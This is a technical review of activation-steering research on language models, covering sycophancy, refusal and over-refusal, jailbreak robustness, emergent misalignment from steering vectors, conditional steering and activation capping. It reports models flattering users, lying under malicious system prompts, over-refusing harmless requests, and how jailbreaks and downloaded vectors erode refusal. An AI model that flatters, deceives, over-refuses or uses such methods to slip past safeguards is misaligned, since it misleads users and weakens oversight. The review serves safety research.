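Steering directly against sycophancy can also make a model less accurate. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a vector meant to reduce sycophancy reduced agreement of every kind. Without steering, the model almost never agreed with false statements about well-established facts, so the main effect there was a 20% drop in its agreement with true ones.

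Role-based vectors may be more selective. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors of this kind achieved 68% to 98% of the sycophancy reduction of a purpose-built CAA vector, while preserving accuracy when the user was right. They also pointed in largely different directions from the CAA vector. A warmth vector could therefore change flattery even if it points in a different direction from a sycophancy vector, so comparing their directions is not enough to rule out this side effect.

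As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have steered a model towards warmth or calm and measured both factual errors and flattery. The summaries reveal invented facts but do not test flattery. The emotion experiments in Claude test flattery without settling how steering affects factual accuracy. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), which used feature steering on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, judged its success by the emotion in the text. A team that adds a warmth vector would therefore need to test for both problems itself. It could use the design from Ibrahim and colleagues, asking each factual question plainly, then with an expression of sadness, then with a false belief, and then with both, and comparing the errors with and without the vector.

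## Refusal and other safety behaviour

Operators use steering to make a model refuse harmful requests more often, to stop it refusing harmless ones, and to reduce traits such as deception and flattery. Published experiments have achieved each of these aims on average. But the first two conflict, because steering towards refusal tends to block harmless requests too, and steering away from it can let harmful ones through. There is much less evidence on users who try to get around the model's safety training. In the most thorough test of steering against over-refusal, steering substantially reduced safety against such users.

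### Adding refusal and taking it away

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed their refusal of harmful ones. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to cause refusal, and removing it tests whether the model needs it to refuse.

A direction can cause refusal without being necessary for every refusal. Suppose a toy model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is high when a request looks harmful, the second is high when the operator's instructions forbid an answer, and the model refuses if either is above 1. Adding (2,0) to an ordinary request at (0,0) causes a refusal. Setting the first number to zero stops the model from refusing harmful requests, but it still refuses a forbidden request at (0,2).

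Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They made one set of directions by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. For a second set, they took harmless questions and contrasted a refusal with a helpful answer to the same question. They then tested one, two, three or five directions at a time, either adding a combination of them,

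h′ = h + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ

or removing every part of the activation that lies in the space the directions span. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. A response counted as a success only if it was also coherent.

By this definition, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional. Adding one direction induced refusal, removing it suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and further directions helped little. But removing the same direction had little effect when the model was instructed to refuse everything. The second set of directions gave less control, and even five were not enough. In Llama, the benefit of more directions largely levelled off at three, yet removing them was ineffective in every setting tested. In Qwen, removal changed some refusals but also made the text much less coherent.

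Adding a direction can make a model refuse even if removing that direction doesn't stop it from refusing. This matters to operators because their own rules cause many refusals. A bank's assistant, for example, may have instructions not to recommend investments, and experiments on harmful requests may be a poor guide to how steering affects that rule. The study is small, with two models and 50 requests per setting. It also found that several distinct directions could control refusal of harmful requests about equally well, which is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that refusal vectors can be interchangeable.

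### More refusal of harmful requests

An early test of feature steering for safety shows how serious the drawbacks of extra refusal can be. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already undergone extensive safety training. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after the sixth layer. They found fewer than 100 candidates for a refusal feature by checking which features were active while the model refused one obviously dangerous request. They then amplified candidates on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that raised refusal most consistently.

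To steer, they held this feature at a fixed value, c, at every token. If f is the feature's normal value and d is its direction, the operation is

h′ = h + (c − f)d

If c is 12, the formula adds 4 copies of d when the feature is already at 8, and 12 copies when it is at 0. The steering is therefore strongest when the model shows no sign of refusing, as is usual with a harmless request.

O'Brien and colleagues compared two values of c with the original model and with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering:

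| Measure | Original model | Safety prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Success of multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
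| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

WildGuard includes adversarial prompts. XSTest includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The multi-turn attacks are designed to elicit harmful responses over the course of a conversation. Steering made these attacks much less successful, so it improved safety on more than simple requests. However, the safety prompt gave about the same protection as the stronger setting and had almost no effect on knowledge or mathematics.

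Steering didn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On WildGuard, the original model refused harmful requests 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones. This gap fell to 50 points with the feature set to 10 and to 28 points with it set to 12. The vector in the last-layer example didn't improve the model's ability to distinguish them either.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so its lower scores came from wrong answers. On the multiple-choice knowledge test, it chose option C far more often than any other. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could lower the scores even more, which suggests that feature steering in general caused the damage, rather than a particular conflict between safety and ability.

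The same trade-off was less severe in a shorter test on Llama 3.1 8B. Refusal of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80% and refusal of harmless ones from 3% to 12%, while the general knowledge score fell from 68% to 59%. Both experiments used fairly small autoencoders, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that larger ones might contain more precise refusal features.

*PatchBench* (2026) reports the same conflict with ordinary vectors. In its tests, adding a refusal vector to every request led to a high refusal rate on harmful prompts but noticeably worse performance on harmless ones, even though the researchers chose the strength to limit the damage. Several methods therefore use conditional steering or adjust the strength for each request, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes.

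### Less over-refusal

An operator whose assistant rejects too many harmless questions wants the opposite change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that measuring the drop in over-refusal is not enough, because a model that answers everything would pass. They also ask whether steering leaves everything else alone, a property they call specificity, and they divide it into three parts:

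- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. Here, the model should still refuse harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unfamiliar or hostile conditions, such as jailbreaks.

Their table of twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks lists none that had tested robust specificity.

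Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They made each vector from 256 training examples and included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the methods would preserve proper refusal. They chose each steering strength to increase answers to harmless requests while limiting answers to harmful ones. To test robustness, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known jailbreaks, making 2,500 prompts.

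The table shows the results before and after steering for the method closest to CAA. The last two columns are safety scores from a classifier that detects harmful answers:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
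| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

General specificity mostly held. Across the five methods, only one trained steering vector, in Qwen, caused statistically significant losses in fluency, knowledge or mathematics. The mathematics test could not have detected a loss in Gemma, though, because Gemma failed to follow the required answer format and scored zero even without steering. Control specificity also mostly held, with the clearest losses in the two Llama models.

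Robust specificity failed in all 20 combinations of model and method, with safety under jailbreaks falling by 5 to 30 percentage points. Before steering, one method removes any overlap between the over-refusal direction and the direction for proper refusal. Its losses were generally smaller, but still 9 to 25 points.

Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in Qwen's activations. Adding a jailbreak to a harmful request moved its activation towards those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests then also makes it more willing to answer the jailbroken one. A probe or steering method that relies on the same separation between harmful and harmless activations could have the same problem.

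The larger drop in safety under jailbreaks may also be partly due to how log-odds convert to probabilities. A fixed change in log-odds has the largest effect on requests where the model is nearly undecided. In Llama 3.1 8B, a change that lowers safety on plain requests from 97% to 93% would lower safety under jailbreaks from 55% to about 33%, not far from the measured 27%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the same calculation predicts 80% under jailbreaks, and the measured value is 77%. A small loss on plain requests can therefore accompany a much larger one under jailbreaks. But the calculation doesn't explain the results for Qwen or Gemma, where safety under jailbreaks fell far more than it predicts.

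A team could use jailbreaks as well as plain requests to choose the vector or its strength. Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new attacks. Their test used existing jailbreaks, and an attacker who adapts to the steered model might do better.

### Less flattery and deception

Steering can greatly reduce sycophancy on standard tests. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a reduction in all 30 configurations tested. In one, the sycophancy rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.5% to 24.3%. Even the three models with the best results still had rates near 25%.

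The flattery that remains after steering may be harder to notice. In *Beacon* (2025), steering reduced open emotional agreement more than hedged agreement, where the model avoids conflict by cautiously accepting the user's view. The detailed analysis covers only 15 errors before steering and 11 afterwards, so it is weak evidence about how common the problem is, but it is still a good reason to read the steered answers instead of counting only explicit agreement.

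*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* offers a better test for flattery by presenting both sides of each question. A model that agrees that cats are better than dogs may have a stable preference, but if it also agrees that dogs are better than cats, it is probably following the user. In Llama 3 8B, the sycophancy vector described earlier reduced agreement on such topics by 89%. It reduced agreement with well-established truths far less, although the model had accepted both kinds of statement about equally often before steering.

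Flattering and factual agreement occupied largely different parts of the model's activation space at the layer studied. The steering vector, which came from a simple contrast between agreement and disagreement, overlapped equally with both. A method that also used the difference between the two kinds of agreement might be better at reducing flattery while sparing factual agreement.

Honesty is a useful test of the claim about dispositions and knowledge, because a model can know an answer and still lie. The MASK benchmark checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three forms of steering on Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than most models studied in this field. The share of honest answers rose from 53.6% without steering to between 75.5%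 and 81.2% with it. The gain was largest for questions about known or supplied facts and smaller for unfamiliar types of question, such as those about statistics.

These gains do not require new knowledge, since the benchmark compares the model's answers with its existing beliefs. They also show that steering can work under some pressure. But even with the best method, about a fifth of the answers were still dishonest. A person who keeps trying different prompts would also be a harder test than the benchmark's fixed ones.

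### Spillover between behaviours

A steering vector may have its intended effect and still change other safety behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured these side effects with five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their 17 datasets cover seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour (including sycophancy), reasoning, honesty and factuality, and moral and political judgement. They steered for fewer hallucinations, less bias or more compliance with harmful requests. Safety teams want less compliance with harmful requests, so the results for that third aim show that refusal is connected to other behaviours, but not how a vector that increases refusal would affect them.

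For each vector, they calculated the typical change on the datasets outside its target area:

spillover = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² )

where y is the score on a dataset before steering, y′ is the score afterwards and n is the number of datasets. If three scores change by 6, −8 and 0 points, the result is about 5.8. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, so a high value means that behaviour changed a lot, whether or not it got worse.

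Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most. The highest average spillover into a single area was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models, and individual losses in social behaviour reached 76%. In Qwen, reducing one form of bias sometimes increased another. Steering against hallucination moved political answers left in Gemma and right in Llama, so a side effect measured in one model may go in the opposite direction in another.

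In Siu and colleagues' tests, reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, which seems to conflict with the large losses that O'Brien and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Siu and colleagues rejected vectors that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary requests. When they dropped this check, spillover into other behaviours often more than doubled. Conditional steering reduced spillover again for most steering purposes but did not eliminate it. In one case, conditional steering to reduce hallucination left Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

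Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B towards each of about 50 behaviours and had another model score every response on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 per steering vector. The median effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, but random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007.

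Most of this variation followed a single trade-off between longer, more detailed answers and short ones. Many effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, whereas steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing the directions of two vectors cannot predict this asymmetry, because their similarity is the same in either order. Such comparisons explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

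*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* cites a finding by Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) that vectors built for harmless purposes can weaken refusal. A common safety check measures how similar a new vector is to the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal, so a vector that passes the check may still weaken refusal.

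One proposed method forecasts a steering vector's side effects using probes and a model of how the vector's effect travels through later layers, both learned from unsteered text. In 68% to 78% of flagged cases, it correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease. That is accurate enough to help a team decide what to test first, but not to replace the tests.

### Broad misalignment from a narrow vector

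The most worrying side effects come from vectors made from a badly trained model. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, which they call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could transfer the problem to a model without this training.

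In one study, researchers made vectors from the average difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of the original, then added them to the original model's activations. They tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On two sets of harmful requests, the original models gave coherent harmful answers at most 4.3% of the time. Adding vectors from models fine-tuned on insecure code raised the rate to between 11% and 62%, and in every case the rate was higher than in the fine-tuned model. Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

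Vectors from training on secure code did not produce a comparable increase, so the harm depends on what the vector contains. Emergent misalignment originally referred to bad behaviour on open-ended questions, which can occur in models that still refuse direct harmful requests. Cao and colleagues mainly tested harmful requests, so their results are stronger evidence of a widespread loss of refusal than of a general change in the model's values.

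At the highest steering strength they tested, the rate of coherent harmful answers fell to zero, but only 4 of 313 responses were coherent at all. A team that looked only at the harm score could conclude that steering had made the model safe, when the model had mostly stopped giving coherent answers.

An operator is unlikely to make a vector from insecure code on purpose, but might download a vector of unknown origin or make one from a fine-tuned model whose training data contains unsafe examples. Testing the model without the vector would miss the problem, because steering doesn't change the weights. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the model with the vector switched on. Given the losses Goyal and Daumé found, that evaluation should include jailbreaks even when the vector is only meant to change the model's tone.

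## Steering only when it is needed

A refusal vector that is always on makes a model refuse many harmless requests along with the harmful ones. Several methods try to avoid this by testing the prompt before steering, correcting only activations that leave a normal range, or deciding separately for each token whether to steer. All of them depend on a test that can be wrong, and because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate test can trigger mostly on harmless ones.

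### Testing the prompt first

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025) used two vectors in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. One is an ordinary steering vector for refusal. The other, the condition vector, only helps to recognise a type of request and is never added to the model's activations.

To build the condition vector, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each prompt, centred the results and took the direction of greatest variation. They built the refusal vector similarly, from instructions followed by the opening of either a refusal or a helpful answer.

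When a new prompt arrives, the method takes its activation h at a chosen layer and measures how closely it lines up with the condition vector c:

similarity = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

If h is (3,4) and c is (1,0), the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. (Lee and colleagues also apply a function that compresses large values, which changes the numbers slightly.) The method then compares the similarity with a threshold. If the prompt passes this test, the model adds the refusal vector for every token of its answer. Otherwise, it runs as normal.

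A search over the training prompts finds the layer, the threshold and whether a high or a low similarity should trigger steering. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, steering was triggered when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. A team can't copy a threshold from one model to another, because useful thresholds for Hermes 2 Pro lay between 0 and 0.1, while the best values for harmful requests in Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, were between 0.4 and 0.6.

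Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of each that the models refused:

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always on | Harmful, conditional | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, always on | Harmless, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
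| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

Conditional steering kept most of the extra refusals of harmful prompts and removed nearly all the extra refusals of harmless ones. The improvement comes from the test that decides when to steer, which uses differences already present in the model's activations between harmful and harmless requests.

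However, the two groups of prompts were fairly easy to separate. The harmless ones were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so the results are weak evidence of how the test would handle harmless requests that look dangerous. Jailbreaks are a bigger worry. Goyal and Daumé found that they shift activations towards those of harmless prompts, which could stop the test from detecting them.

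The same method can enforce an operator's own rules. Lee and colleagues made condition vectors for topics such as legal opinions and health advice, and combined them so that either would trigger a refusal. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything except one topic, which would suit a specialised assistant. This restriction also worked on topics absent from the training prompts, including gambling and financial advice, but it worked less well when the permitted topic was close in meaning to the others.

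### Why most steered requests can be harmless

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its test catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly fires on 1% of the rest:

| | Steered | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The service leaves almost 99% of its traffic alone, but about 91% of the requests it steers are harmless. The test is accurate on both harmful and harmless requests, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them causes the service to steer more harmless requests than harmful ones.

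A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts hides this problem. Lee and colleagues chose their thresholds on such a set by maximising the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged requests that are harmful (P) with the share of harmful requests that the test flags (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The test in the example has an F1 score of 0.97 when harmful and harmless requests are equal in number. Its score drops to 0.16 on the million requests because precision falls from 99% to under 9%. A team should therefore choose the threshold based on the proportion of harmful requests it expects in real traffic.

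A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more harm. For most steered requests to be harmful, a test that still caught 95% of harmful requests would have to fire on fewer than about 1 in 1,050 harmless ones. A stricter threshold that caught 80% of harmful requests and fired on 0.1% of harmless ones would steer 800 harmful and 999 harmless requests, and would miss 200 harmful ones instead of 50. Whether that is better depends on how much damage a missed request can do.

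Such low error rates are also hard to check. At an error rate of 0.1%, a test of 500 harmless prompts would produce at least one false alarm at most about half the time. A team would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts and see no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

The measured results show the same imbalance. In Hermes 2 Pro, conditional steering raised refusal by 64 percentage points on harmful prompts and by 1.4 points on harmless ones. If those rates held for the million requests, the service would gain 640 correct refusals and about 14,000 wrong ones. Always-on steering would cause roughly 900,000 wrong refusals. The test would prevent nearly all of these, but the remaining errors could annoy many users.

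The other way to limit the damage is to make the steering milder. Always-on steering made Hermes 2 Pro refuse 91.8% of harmless prompts. At that rate, the model would refuse about 9,200 of the 9,990 harmless requests steered in the example. Steering that spoiled only 5% of harmless answers would spoil about 500. The steering should therefore be weak enough that a harmless request still gets a useful answer when it triggers the test by mistake. A team should check this on harmless requests that trigger the test, because these probably resemble harmful ones. The model may already be close to refusing them, so even mild steering could have a large effect.

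### Keeping activations within a normal range

Activation capping applies a larger correction the further an activation has strayed. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used it to keep a model close to its usual helpful persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play up to 275 characters, such as a jester, an oracle and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions, and a judge model checked whether the answers adopted the role. The researchers averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the average across characters from the average for the model's normal answers. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a high component along it means that the model is behaving like its usual self.

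Models can move away from this persona without any attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it during coding and writing tasks but drifted when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Drift makes harmful answers more likely, although the axis doesn't measure harm directly. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon.

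Capping sets a floor, τ, for the component along the axis. With v scaled to length 1, the operation is

h′ = h + max(τ − h·v, 0) v

If the floor is 5, capping raises a component of 3 by 2 and does not change a component of 7, which is already above the floor. Always-on steering with a push of 2 would also have raised the 7 to 9.

To set the floor, Lu and colleagues measured this component in 912,000 responses, including both normal answers and role-play. Of the floors they tried, the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that the average normal answer also lies near this value. Many ordinary activations will therefore fall slightly below the floor, so capping probably changes many harmless responses, but only by small amounts.

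Capping one layer was not enough. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of each model. Lu and colleagues then tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona willing to help with harmful requests. Without capping, such jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

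The 60% is a relative reduction. If a model gave harmful answers to 80% of the jailbreaks without capping, it would still give them to about 32% with capping. Lu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the layers and floor using the same tests they report, so the results may be worse on new attacks and tasks. The attacks all worked by changing the model's persona, which is what capping resists, so capping could be less effective against other kinds of jailbreak.

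They also replayed several conversations with capping on. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that the model was becoming conscious, and the capped version answered more cautiously. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version identified the signs of a crisis. These examples show why a correction that acts throughout a conversation could be useful, but there were only a few, and the user's messages stayed the same whatever the capped model answered.

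The normal range can also depend on the user's language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages in Qwen 3 32B. If a model's normal answers in some language fall below the English floor, capping will steer them even when nothing is wrong. Operators of a multilingual service would need to check the floor in every language it supports.

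### Deciding for each token

Lee and colleagues' method checks the prompt once, so it can't respond if an answer goes wrong partway through. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, an April 2026 study, tested methods that check each token as the model processes it. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B malicious system prompts, with instructions either to hide a mistake the model had made at work or to be cold towards upset users.

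For each behaviour, they trained a probe to separate activations from good and bad answers. The probe supplies both the steering direction and a threshold, m. If a token's component along the direction, p, is below m, one method moves it to a fixed target value. The other, the mirror method, adds an amount that grows with the distance from the threshold:

p′ = p + 2α(m − p)

Neither method changes tokens above the threshold. If m is 5 and α is 1, the mirror method moves a component of 3 to 7 and a component of 4.9 to 5.1. The first method, with a target of 8, would move both to 8. The size of the mirror method's change also depends on α. At an α of 4, which the researchers used for honesty in Llama, it would move the component of 3 to 19.

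The table compares the best settings in Llama. A judge model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100, and the knowledge scores come from MMLU, the multiple-choice test, with the same vector switched on:

| Condition | Honesty | Knowledge, honesty vector | Compassion | Knowledge, compassion vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 82.2 | 81 | 82.2 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
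| Every token steered equally | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Moved to a target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

The main advantage of selective steering over steering every token was that it preserved knowledge better. It did not generally restore good behaviour better, and the mirror method restored less honesty. In Qwen, steering every token scored 80 for honesty, compared with 66 for the target method and 54 for the mirror method. The order was reversed for compassion, where steering every token scored 71, the target method 77 and the mirror method 78.

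Under honesty steering, the target method lost 16 points on the knowledge test because the threshold was wrong for ordinary text. In Llama, many tokens from neutral questions fell near or below the honesty threshold, so the method pushed them towards the target even though they needed no correction. The mirror method probably did less damage because it barely moves tokens that are just below the threshold.

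False alarms are harder to avoid when the test runs on every token. If a test wrongly fired on 1% of tokens, independently, a harmless 500-token answer would have a more than 99% chance of being steered at least once. Real errors tend to cluster, so this figure is only a guide, but the risk of false alarms is another reason to keep the correction small.

The benefit of selective steering was clearer in long conversations. The researchers ran 20 conversations of 5 turns about concealed failures and 40 conversations of 10 turns with a simulated user in distress. All three methods restored honesty and compassion across the turns. But when every token was steered equally, the compassionate answers became less coherent over time, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%. This repetition stayed stable with the mirror method, and the target method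 fell in between. Both selective methods took almost the same time per token as the unsteered model when serving one request at a time.

The methods worked much better when they also steered the prompt. When the target method steered only the answer tokens, Llama's honesty score fell from 77 to 42. Steering may therefore work partly by weakening the malicious instructions as the model processes them. An operator who steers only the output would probably get a much smaller effect.

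A test on activations can also respond to problems that don't come from the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it less honest on the MASK benchmark. An honesty vector from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's score from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. Broader bad behaviour improved less, with the rate of misaligned answers falling from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

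*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) makes steering even more selective by changing only some of the numbers in an activation. It first finds the numbers that reliably differ between examples with and without the unwanted behaviour. At each token that triggers the test for steering, it then changes only the ones among them whose current value looks more typical of the unwanted examples.

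The comparison used steering strengths that kept losses in fluency and knowledge within fixed limits. In Gemma 3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering. A method that scaled the vector using a probe reduced this to 3.52%, and adding the selection of individual numbers reduced it to 0.48%. In Qwen 3 1.7B, the same addition reduced the rate from 4.06% to 2.32%. Both models are small, and the test measured toxic language rather than answers to dangerous requests, so the size of the gain may not carry over to refusal.

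The rule for choosing numbers assumes that wanted and unwanted behaviour are equally likely beforehand. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest lowering the assumed probability of unwanted behaviour when most traffic is harmless, but they have not tested this. In the earlier example, where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful request would have to be 999 times as likely as a harmless one to produce the observed evidence before the request was as likely to be harmful as harmless.

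## Factual knowledge and truthfulness

An operator who wants a more truthful assistant could mean any of four changes:

- The model never learned a fact, such as the price of a product launched last week, and steering would have to supply it.
- The model learned the right answer but gives a different one, such as a popular misconception, and steering would have to bring out the answer it holds.
- The model doesn't know the answer and invents one, and steering would have to make it admit ignorance.
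- The model knows something dangerous, and steering would have to stop it from saying so.

Only the first change requires new information. The other three change how the model uses what it already knows, so they are closer to changes in disposition. An experiment that doesn't distinguish the four can make steering look more or less capable than it is.

### Imitating public figures

The most direct case against supplying facts is the comparison of steering with prompting by Bas and Novak, whose paper is also listed as *What Can We Actually Steer?* These are the average trait scores for four of their five types of behaviour:

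| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

For each of the 50 behaviours, the researchers wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for the opposite or neutral behaviour. They paired each prompt with 20 questions, which gave 200 examples per behaviour, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations, as in CAA. They then added the resulting vector at layer 15 of the model's 32 layers. The prompting condition used a short role instruction that began "You are".

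The prompting score is a problem for their interpretation. A short instruction to be Marie Curie contains little of her biography, so if the prompted model imitated her well, it must already have known most of the relevant facts. The low steering score would then mean that the vector failed to bring out this knowledge, and the experiment would not test whether a vector can supply a missing fact. One caption in the paper lists the much larger Llama 2 70B as the prompting baseline, which would weaken this argument, although an 8-billion-parameter model probably also knows the outline of Marie Curie's life.

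Bas and Novak did not measure factual accuracy. Their judge model scored answers only on the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question, so a convincing imitation of a person could score well even if it got the date of a Nobel Prize wrong.

Some of Bas and Novak's other results also fit poorly with the division between dispositions and knowledge. Writing in capital letters requires no biographical facts, yet steering often did worse at it than prompting. Subbiah and colleagues had better results with capitals for emphasis, perhaps because that is an easier target or because they chose the best layer for each trait. Bas and Novak used one layer for every trait, and they accept that searching over several layers might improve results for the behaviours that seemed impossible to steer.

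Even the order of the categories changes within the paper. In the experiment on steering strength, stock characters and writing styles peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. In the main comparison, personality traits scored far above stock characters, and public figures were the only category that did badly in both.

The average coherence of 49.3 for steered answers needs similar care. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that coherence fell sharply as strength increased, approaching zero at the top of the range. They describe the 49.3 as an average across all trials, but don't state which strengths went into it or into the trait scores. If coherence were 88, the same as with prompting, at ten of the strengths and 10.6 at the other ten, the average would be 49.3 even though half of the strengths did no damage. The true curve is certainly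 less abrupt, but an operator can't use an average over all strengths to judge how coherent the model would be at a well-chosen one.

A direct test would be to ask the model factual questions about Marie Curie with a role prompt, with a steering vector and with neither, and mark the answers right or wrong. The steering would have to be weak enough to keep the text coherent. To test whether a vector can supply missing facts, researchers would need facts the model cannot have learned, such as invented ones. Wang and colleagues did something close to this with code names, and their results don't fit a simple rule that steering cannot add knowledge.

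### Bringing out facts the model already holds

In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, the best-known early attempt to make a model more truthful by steering. The method builds on the observation that a model's activations can separate true statements from false ones even when its answers are false.

For each attention head, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones, and they selected the heads whose probes were most accurate. As the model wrote, they shifted the output of each selected head in the direction associated with truth, in proportion to how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction.

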